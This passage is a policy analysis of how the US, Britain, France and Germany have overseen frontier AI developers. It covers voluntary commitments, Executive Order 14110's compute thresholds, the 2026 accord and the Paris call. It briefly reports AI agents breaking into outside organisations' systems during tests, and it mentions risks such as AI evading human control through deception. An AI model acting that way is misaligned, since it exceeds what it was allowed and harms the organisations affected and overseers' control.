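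Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters. Each of the 16 companies could earn three points, for a possible total of 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 earned none. The total was 8 out of 48, or 17 percent, which matches the average in the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9 percent, which does not match the individual scores.

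Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute. They were also the only two to show that they had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they did not make models that produce either.

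These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company has good reasons not to disclose how it protects its parameters, so a zero does not prove that it broke a promise. The wording of the commitments also left a lot to judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of the points, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if each had awarded points at random about half the time. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, even though its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse. A minister or a customer has little chance of telling whether a company has kept a promise when researchers who have read hundreds of documents cannot easily do so.

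### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part placed duties on developers. That part was the only binding oversight of frontier developers that either national government introduced that year.

The duties concerned "dual-use foundation models", defined in the Federal Register (2023) as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, suit a wide range of contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Biden gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. With the last example, the American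 government officially recognised a possible loss of control, two days before Vice President Harris left it out of her London speech. Safeguards did not exempt a model, since users may find a way round them.

Officials could not apply this definition until somebody had tested the model, but developers were supposed to report while a model was still in training or only planned. Biden therefore set provisional thresholds that a company could check in advance, and told the commerce secretary to replace them with better ones and keep those up to date.

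| What the company had | Provisional threshold | What it had to report |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Training plans, who owned the parameters, security measures, safety test results |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training | The same |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast links between machines | Its existence, location and total computing power |

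The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because a model that learns from DNA or protein sequences can be much smaller than a chatbot and still be useful to someone designing a pathogen. The general threshold was high. Training Llama 3.1, which came out nine months after the order, took a little over a third of that amount of computation.

The cluster threshold was meant to reveal who could train such a model, whether or not they had announced plans to. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in

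10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

In practice, developers use perhaps 40 percent of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so the training run would take about a month. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of the H100 chips Nvidia was then selling.

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Critics objected that Congress had written it to secure supplies of physical goods, not to monitor software research. The duties were so limited because the act lets a president collect information but is much harder to read as a power to license AI models. Developers had to report the results of tests based on guidance from NIST. Until NIST had written that guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they had already done on biological weapons,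 software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had done no such tests had no results to report. Officials could not use these provisions to stop a release, even if the results alarmed them.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. He relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

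### What agencies had done by January 2025

Agencies carried out most of the order's early tasks on time. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, and the department proposed its rule for cloud companies. By the end of July NIST had published guidance on generative AI and secure software development, along with a draft on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The American testing institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August. By the order's first anniversary, the White House counted more than 100 completed actions.

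The reporting system was only partly in place when Donald Trump returned to office. The Commerce Department had run a pilot survey of developers and, in September 2024, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule. It had also not published what developers told it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports changed any official's decision.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted 448 days. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. The duty to report lapsed just as models were reaching the threshold. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was among the first models that outside researchers estimated had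 taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Some of what Biden had set up survived, including the testing institute. Wang and colleagues note that nobody cancelled the companies' 2023 promises either. A president gains little by cancelling promises that place no burden on the government and that companies can interpret for themselves.

### Trump's voluntary framework and the accord of September 2026

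Trump did not reject all federal oversight. In a December 2025 order, the White House told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws, and the order was meant at least as much to limit those laws as to learn about the models.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which introduced the 30-day period of early access, came closer to Biden's concerns. The Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Trump's order applies to "covered frontier models". Officials had wanted 90 days with each model, but Trump postponed the signing amid worries about overregulation and accepted 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House's *Promoting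 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out using this voluntary framework to create a mandatory one.

Biden required developers to report but did not require them to give officials a model to test. Trump asked for the model itself, which is more useful to a tester than a company's summary of its own results, but developers may refuse.

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company accepted four layers of control. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use,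 including whether they hack into systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure that managers fix the problems.

This is better designed than the promises of 2023 in one respect, because each company now has to appoint an outsider to examine its controls. But the companies agreed on no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show those reports to the government or the public. Anyone repeating the study by Wang and colleagues would again depend on what companies chose to publish. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made promises to Biden, did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*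 (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

The signatories accepted that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. A presidential task force can coordinate agencies and pressure companies, but it cannot make the accord enforceable. That would take an act of Congress or a use of existing powers like Biden's.

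### The Congress elected in November 2026

Voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majority at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives. AI was a campaign issue, and 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

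The Democratic majority is large, but not large enough to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, including 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore expects that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

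Democrats also disagree about what they want. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, favours enforceable safety standards from NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Other proposals would make developers liable for harm, or give AI companies federal charters like those of banks. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December about which ideas could be included in a final law. Chuck Schumer, whose 2023 framework did not settle what a law should contain, will lead the Senate majority.

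The FRONTIER Act shows how hard the bargaining may be. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it together. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it to require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her version would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would probably please her own party, but she would lose an ally she needs to reach 60 votes in the Senate or to persuade the president.

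Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto is an advantage because it could push Congress towards a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This assumes that Trump would sign some law on frontier models. The best evidence that he might is the accord's sentence about codifying its four layers. He could hardly call it harmful to require what he had praised companies for promising. Trump's dismissal of guardrails in September is evidence that he might not sign.

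Congress will be able to learn more about the companies even if it passes no legislation. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and summon executives. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review. For now this is only a request, but a committee with subpoena power can require answers, and the president cannot veto a subpoena.

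### Britain's promised bill

Rishi Sunak kept to his decision "not to rush to regulate" after the Bletchley summit. In February 2024 his ministers published their response to the consultation on the 2023 white paper. They kept its non-statutory approach and pointed out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported it. The companies' support is weak evidence that the policy is safe, because the policy imposes no duties on them. The ministers also cited support from safety experts, which is stronger evidence.

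In the response, ministers conceded that they might, in certain circumstances, need binding measures for the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, though Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* notes that they had no short-term plans for any.

Before the election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised to go further and introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, as saying that Labour would put the existing voluntary codes for frontier AI "on a statutory footing". The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, the annual statement of its plans for legislation. Bird & Bird observed that the speech did not name an AI bill, though the press had expected one.

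No such bill has followed. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the Trump administration. A bill was also difficult to draft. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* pointed to disagreement about which risks were most urgent and uncertainty about how to evaluate future systems, which made it unclear what the law should require. It added that developers know much more about their models than governments do.

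By 2026 ministers were defending voluntary cooperation as a policy in its own right. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate from January in which a minister said that working closely with laboratories had allowed the AI Security Institute to test more than 30 models, and called this "the best way to proceed". In a House of Commons answer in May, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, listed testing, a private industry of AI auditors, and "robust regulation at the point of use". Regulation at the point of use meant that Britain regulated applications and left the models themselves to voluntary arrangements, much as France, Germany and Italy had proposed in their joint paper.

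The government did plan other laws on AI. *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* promised legislation for an AI Growth Lab, where companies could try out products under supervision. Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, described the lab as a way to remove regulatory barriers to the use of AI. Lack of parliamentary time therefore cannot fully explain the missing frontier bill.

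Andy Burnham's government has used stronger language. Narayan (2026), by then attending cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

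The comparison supports his point that laws need capable institutions. It also supports his critics, because the inspectors of 1833 enforced an act of Parliament and could enter a mill without the owner's permission. The institute has many more experts than the inspectorate had at first, but no right of entry. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection that the speech contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers.

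A week later, on 19 October, ministers proposed something more concrete, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and transport. The amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

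If Smith is right, Britain could acquire a legal power to examine frontier models without passing an AI act. But this power would depend on regulations that nobody has written, and British officials would struggle to enforce it in the United States. Members of the House of Lords want Parliament to be more explicit. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and that Lord Birt has proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government has rejected the single regulator.

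In November the House of Commons' business, innovation, science and trade committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training, require independent checks of developers' claims and block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence. This would let the institute remain a scientific adviser while the regulator dealt with uncooperative companies.

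Burnham has not taken up the proposal. On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute, according to 10 Downing Street. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, in The Week, cites the *Financial Times*' view that AI had seemed largely peripheral to him when he took office. In early December 2026, 29 months after the King's Speech, Britain still had no law binding developers of frontier models, and the government had not published a bill to create one.

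### Speed, flexibility and reversal

The American record supports the argument for acting quickly. Biden had promises from seven companies within three months of the first White House meeting, and a legal duty to report was due by the following January. Congress was still holding hearings in 2023. If the administration had waited for a law, it would have had neither the promises nor the reporting duty, and there might have been no testing institute for Trump to keep.

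The argument applies less well to Britain. A president facing a divided Congress accepts a weaker measure because he cannot get a stronger one, but Sunak had a majority in the House of Commons and Labour won a much larger one in 2024. British ministers could have passed a law once they knew what they wanted it to require. Sunak argued that nobody yet understood the models well enough to write good rules. This was plausible when his testers had barely started, but it became less so with every model they examined, and neither he nor his successors said what they would need to learn before they legislated.

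Flexibility is a weaker argument against new legislation in both countries, because a law can be flexible too. Biden let the commerce secretary revise the compute thresholds, and Congress or Parliament could delegate the same task. Legislators would set the duty to report and the penalty for refusing, and officials would adjust the technical definition as training methods improved. The British amendment on AI incidents follows this pattern. A badly drafted law would still be harder to correct than a badly drafted order, which matters most for provisions that legislators cannot easily delegate, such as who counts as a developer.

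Despite these advantages, oversight without legislation is easy to reverse. Trump ended the reporting duty by signing an order, whereas repealing a statute would have required both houses of Congress, and probably 60 votes in the Senate. The Senate rule that makes an American AI law so hard to pass would also have protected it from repeal. A British law would have less protection, since a new government with a majority can repeal its predecessor's laws, but that government would have to act openly and defend the repeal in Parliament. Ministers could let Labour's promise lapse by not introducing a bill.

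The freedom to reverse policy can also be useful. It let Trump drop Biden's order, but it also let him set up early access to models 17 months later, once he had become worried about cyberattacks. A government that expects to change its mind may value this freedom. Developers and foreign governments have more reason to dislike it, because they cannot plan around duties that may disappear at the next election. The companies that signed the accord in September 2026 can expect a new president in January 2029, and the accord does not oblige that president to continue it or the companies to keep their auditors.

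## How France came to oppose binding rules on AI models

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models to the AI Act. France would have to accept these duties, soften them or find allies to block them. Emmanuel Macron could not put off the issue as Rishi Sunak could in Britain, where the government had not drafted a law on frontier models.

### Investment before regulation

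Macron spent that day at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, and talked mostly about money. He announced 500 million euros to "create champions" in AI, according to AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023), and promised to "invest like crazy", as Vanham (2023) reported in a *Fortune* newsletter. The French government's press release, *France 2030* (2023), describes a less direct approach, in which the money would pay for five to ten research and training centres so that France would have many more AI specialists by 2030.

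Arthur Mensch, who wanted to build AI models, was also on stage. His company, Mistral, had just raised 105 million euros. He told Macron that Europe could not afford to depend too much on its partners for such an important technology, and asked how France and Europe would help European champions to emerge, according to a transcript in French Tech Journal.

Macron was still open to regulation at this stage. Outlook India's *French President Emmanuel Macron Wants To Boost AI* (2023) reports that he asked for "smart" rules that would not hold the technology back. He was more specific on 17 November, when he told a start-up event that the AI Act should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The next day, France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, which made almost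 the same distinction.

On 8 December, the EU's negotiators nevertheless agreed on some binding rules for models. Macron criticised the result in Toulouse three days later. Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023) presents his remark as a judgement of the whole plan, but the longer quotation in Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* suggests a narrower complaint. He objected to regulating much faster and more strictly than Europe's main competitors, and he was especially worried about the rules on foundation models. He said that Britain, which he considered just ahead of France, would have no such rules, and that both countries were far behind the United States and China.

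Macron's comparison with Britain was accurate, but his comparison with the United States and China was less so, because developers there already had some obligations. Six weeks earlier, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government, and China had required security assessments for many public generative AI services since August. Macron was right, though, that the EU would go further than the United States in some respects.

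### Mistral's case for regulating applications

Mensch had made the argument for regulating uses a day before Macron did. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November, he called a foundation model an engine and wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He compared models with C, a programming language that people can use to write malware. Governments ban malware and protect networks against it, but they do not regulate the language. Mensch saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified treating them differently.

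In the same series of posts, he supported binding product safety rules that would be stricter for a diagnostic tool than for entertainment software. He also thought the voluntary commitments companies were making at the time had little value. His position on applications was more demanding than many of his critics acknowledged, but it left the models themselves unregulated.

The main weakness of the comparison with C is that a language model can supply knowledge its user lacks. A C compiler translates what a programmer has written, so anyone who writes a virus in C has to know how. The engine is also a poor example for Mensch. EU law requires manufacturers to get emissions approval for engines used in excavators and similar machines before anyone installs them, because the builder of the excavator cannot redesign the engine.

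### Cédric O and Mistral's access to the government

Mistral had unusually good access to the state for a company of its size. Bloomberg (2023) named Mensch among the guests at a meeting on AI at the Élysée, the president's office, shortly before VivaTech. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, also lists a dinner with Macron and a meeting with Roberto Viola, who headed the European Commission's digital department, just over two months after Mistral was founded.

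Mistral also had the help of Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, who then became an adviser to the company and a shareholder. In 2023 he and two other business figures started an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. O and Mensch both sat on a committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI. As a minister, O had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant having different rules from the United States.

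According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's public ethics authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. The group also relays a report that his Mistral shares had earned him 23 million euros. Mistral is unlisted, so this would be a gain only on paper unless he had sold the shares. The group cites no ruling that he had broken the authority's conditions.

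O argued publicly, as the letter did, that the Act would leave Europe dependent on others. His change of position is easier to explain than his critics suggest. The 2022 draft law covered uses of AI and barely addressed the models behind them, whereas the June 2023 text put new duties on the models' developers. Someone could support strict rules on uses and oppose the duties on developers, as Mistral did. O had a financial interest in this distinction, but that does not make it wrong.

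Critics infer that this access produced the French position. Their most vivid evidence is a remark by Stanislas Polu, founder of another French AI company, Dust, who also dined with Macron. Polu wrote that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next. He was acknowledging influence, but he did not mention the AI Act in the quoted remark. He may have meant the funding announced at VivaTech, soon after a meeting at the Élysée.

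There are other explanations for the policy. Macron had wanted a strong French AI industry since his national strategy of 2018, before Mistral existed, and the German government accepted a similar position on the AI Act even though O had never served in it. The documents show that Mistral's leaders could put their arguments to the people who decided, and that Macron used similar arguments soon afterwards, but not what he would have done otherwise. Mistral most likely strengthened the government's existing preference and gave it a French company to defend.

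### The case for waiting

France's best argument concerned dependence on American suppliers, and it looks stronger now than in 2023. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to suspend the models for every customer (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). A European hospital or bank that had built its software on these models would have lost them without any say. Macron called the ban "strictly nationalist" (SecurityWeek). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

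The episode shows why Europe might want its own model makers, but not that binding rules would have prevented it from having any. Mensch told *Le Monde* after the negotiations that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. The French government could reasonably answer that the Act had become manageable partly because France resisted the Parliament's version, since the negotiators removed many of the duties that the Parliament had wanted. But Macron, speaking in Toulouse after those duties had been removed, was still attacking the rules on models.

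The cost of compliance was a more immediate worry. Mistral had 22 employees, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, so assigning three or four to documentation would have taken up a large share of its staff. Google could employ a whole department to do it. Rules that cost every developer the same amount therefore favour large companies, which in this case were American.

Legislators can avoid most of this problem by reserving the heavier duties for the largest models. The final AI Act does so with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of that, reaching the threshold takes

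10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

The final training run alone would cost 14 to 21 million dollars at a rental price of 2 to 3 dollars per hour. A company with that much to spend can also pay for some testing. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in March 2024 that only GPT-4 was above the threshold, though Google's largest Gemini model probably was too.

But the calculation also shows why a threshold did not satisfy the French government. Mistral had raised 105 million euros in its first round, enough for several such runs, and wanted to compete with OpenAI. Mensch called it a potential "champion européen", as Mediavilla (2023) reported in *Le Figaro*. The threshold would exempt Mistral while it stayed behind the frontier and apply once it caught up. By then Mistral would be much richer, so the objection that small firms cannot bear the cost would be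 much weaker.

Mistral also published the parameters of some of its models for anyone to download. Mediavilla reports that its first model, Mistral 7B, had reached a million downloads by December. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. A law that made developers monitor every use would benefit companies that keep their models on their own servers and would drive open models off the market. The French government could reasonably object to such a duty, but testing before publication is more important for models that developers cannot monitor or withdraw.

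In the joint paper, the three governments also opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. This objection was reasonable in November 2023, because detailed technical requirements could have forced companies to spend money on tests that measured the wrong thing. But legislators can require tests and leave the details to officials, and a voluntary code of conduct would have relied on the same immature testing methods.

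The French position is weakest on the companies that use models. A law that covers only applications, as the Commission's 2021 draft did, makes these companies answer for faults that only the model's developer can correct. Far more French companies, including those in the aircraft, car and energy industries, will use AI models than build them. Exempting model makers from duties could therefore hurt a larger part of French industry than it helps.

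### Mistral's partnership with Microsoft

Mistral had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence. On 26 February 2024, less than three months after the negotiators' agreement, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, an American company. Microsoft would invest 15 million euros, and Mistral would train models and sell access to them on Microsoft's servers.

In a parliamentary answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the French government called it good news for the French and European AI industry that a company as young as Mistral could form a partnership with Microsoft. It relayed Mistral's assurance that the company wanted many distribution channels, and argued that this would reduce the risk of economic concentration. On this view, selling through Microsoft would let a French developer reach customers who already used Microsoft's services.

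Opponents thought the deal discredited the whole campaign. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been planning it during the negotiations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he reported that people involved in the AI Act had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

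Bertuzzi's question was fair, but it is not evidence of an arrangement between Microsoft and Mistral. Microsoft had its own reasons to dislike rules on models and could benefit from Mistral's lobbying without asking for it. Its 15 million euros did not buy control of Mistral, since the sum was less than 1 percent of the roughly 2 billion at which investors had valued the company in December. Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger.

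The deal weakens the sovereignty argument more than it casts doubt on Mistral's honesty. A country can depend on foreigners for the model, for the computers that run it and for access to customers. Mistral reduced dependence on foreign models because it could train its own and owned the result. It remained exposed on computers and customers, because an American company can withdraw its servers as Anthropic withdrew its models. Lighter rules for developers could not change that, because Europe was short of data centres and chips.

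### The AI commission of March 2024

The committee on which Mensch and O sat delivered its report to Macron on 13 March 2024, the same day that the European Parliament approved the AI Act. The economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot chaired the committee, and its members included researchers from Meta and Google. The committee made 25 recommendations and called for public spending of about 5 billion euros a year for five years.

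The commission was reassuring about catastrophic risk. It wanted to stop demonising AI without idealising it, and it expected that AI would neither replace humanity nor solve all its problems in the next few years. This forecast did not cover the longer term. The commission did not build its programme around the possibility that people might lose control of advanced models, although France had signed a declaration on that danger four months earlier. It also recommended a world organisation to evaluate and supervise AI systems, so it did see a need for outside checks.

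Most of the 25 recommendations concerned investment, training, data and public services. The commission's main task was to advise on how France could benefit from AI, so it would have written mostly about investment whoever its members were. The membership probably contributed too, because several members worked for companies that would bear the cost of strict rules on models, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was a prominent sceptic of claims that AI could wipe out humanity.

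### The G7 proposal that Washington declined

By the Paris summit of February 2025, Macron was speaking of a need for rules, though mainly as a way to build trust in the technology, as PressAfrik's *Sommet de Paris* reports. His emphasis had changed more by June 2026, when France hosted the G7 summit in Évian. He urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, according to SecurityWeek. He condemned the American ban on foreign users but welcomed Washington officials' recognition that frontier models could be dangerous.

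France then sought a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the digital minister, held two meetings about it with her G7 counterparts in September and October. She later told the French Senate that the United States had refused to join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe. An anonymous White House official called the French plan vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy.

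The objection about vagueness may have had some merit, since testing and sharing incident reports are different tasks, and sharing reports is much easier to organise. But the refusal fits a wider American policy. Weeks earlier, the US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American agencies had examined them. A G7 testing group would have faced the same difficulty with more governments involved.

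France published a summary of the October meeting under its own name as president of the G7. The summary mentions the possible group, but not as one that all seven members had approved. Le Hénanff intends to resume the talks in December and to use INESIA, the French testing body, to promote the idea in Europe.

### The Paris call of 9 November 2026

Macron next turned to governments and companies willing to sign something without the United States. On 9 November he brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video, including the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security.

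According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Evaluation.** They will set up a common framework for assessing and managing risks, with attention to cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
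- **Incidents.** They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

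The first six states to sign the declaration were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. BetaKit reports that ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, but that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not. Britain joined the meeting but is not on the list of states. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first endorsers, but dpa-AFX and BetaKit do not. The shorter list is more plausible because Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states might take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026).

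Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", as NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates his post. He overstated this, because several governments at the meeting had not signed. Germany is missing from the published lists of participants and signatories, as is the EU, which already had binding rules on models.

Libnanews reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. The public repository could partly address his concern, because if companies report their results in the same format, outsiders can compare models and notice when a developer has published nothing. Developers would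 still decide what was too sensitive to disclose.

### Has France changed its mind?

Macron has changed what he wants governments to oversee. In 2023 he wanted them to regulate uses of AI but not the technology itself. The Paris call covers the most advanced models themselves, including the chance that people lose control of them, and asks developers to submit to independent evaluation however customers use their models. Mensch, who had denied that anything in the behaviour of language models justified new rules, signed it for Mistral.

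The Paris call's methods are much closer to those of 2023. It extends the joint paper's idea of a code of conduct without initial sanctions to more risks, more countries and independent evaluators. But its voluntary form does not prove that Macron still prefers promises to law. France resisted binding rules that the EU was considering in 2023, whereas in November 2026 there was no treaty to sign, and the United States had just rejected a much weaker arrangement.

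Europe is therefore the better test, because Macron can support binding rules there without American consent. In an interview with *Les Echos* on 9 November, he promised to push for European regulation and to persuade the Americans and Canadians to follow, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He said that France was helping to create the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI. Much of the interview concerned children. To protect them, he wants companies to have their models checked before release, and he wants harmful uses banned. He did not say what new duties frontier developers would have or what the penalty would be for ignoring them. Until he does, the Paris call extends France's voluntary approach, though he now accepts much of the case for regulating models, which he rejected in 2023.

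## How Germany came to oppose binding rules on AI models

Germany took much the same position as France in the autumn of 2023, but no German leader could set that position alone, as France's president could. Chancellor Olaf Scholz led a coalition of his Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). Each party ran its own ministries, and several ministries could claim responsibility for AI policy.

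### Who was responsible for what

When Germany's coalition formed in 2021, its members discussed creating a single digital ministry. They dropped the idea partly because other ministries would have had to give up skilled staff, according to *German and U.S. Perspectives on AI Governance* (Cipierre, 2023), a study based on interviews in both countries. The economy ministry, under Robert Habeck of the Greens, and the justice ministry, under Marco Buschmann of the FDP, led Germany's work on the AI Act. The digital and transport ministry, under Volker Wissing, also of the FDP, represented Germany in the G7 talks on a code of conduct for AI developers.

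Habeck's ministry wanted a strong European AI industry and some of the attention AI was attracting. In an internal memo of April 2023, officials recommended making the ministry "visible" in the field because the media were covering AI so widely, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. By November they wanted the Act to set transparency duties for model developers and to regulate mainly applications.

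Wissing put more faith in the G7 code. According to minutes published by the Bundestag (2023), he told parliament's digital committee on 13 December that he had personally proposed it, partly to prepare for the talks on the AI Act. He argued that a shared code gave companies in different countries equal conditions, and that no country or continent could control AI's safety risks alone. His argument about risks is a good one for frontier models, but a voluntary code reduces those risks only if developers follow it.

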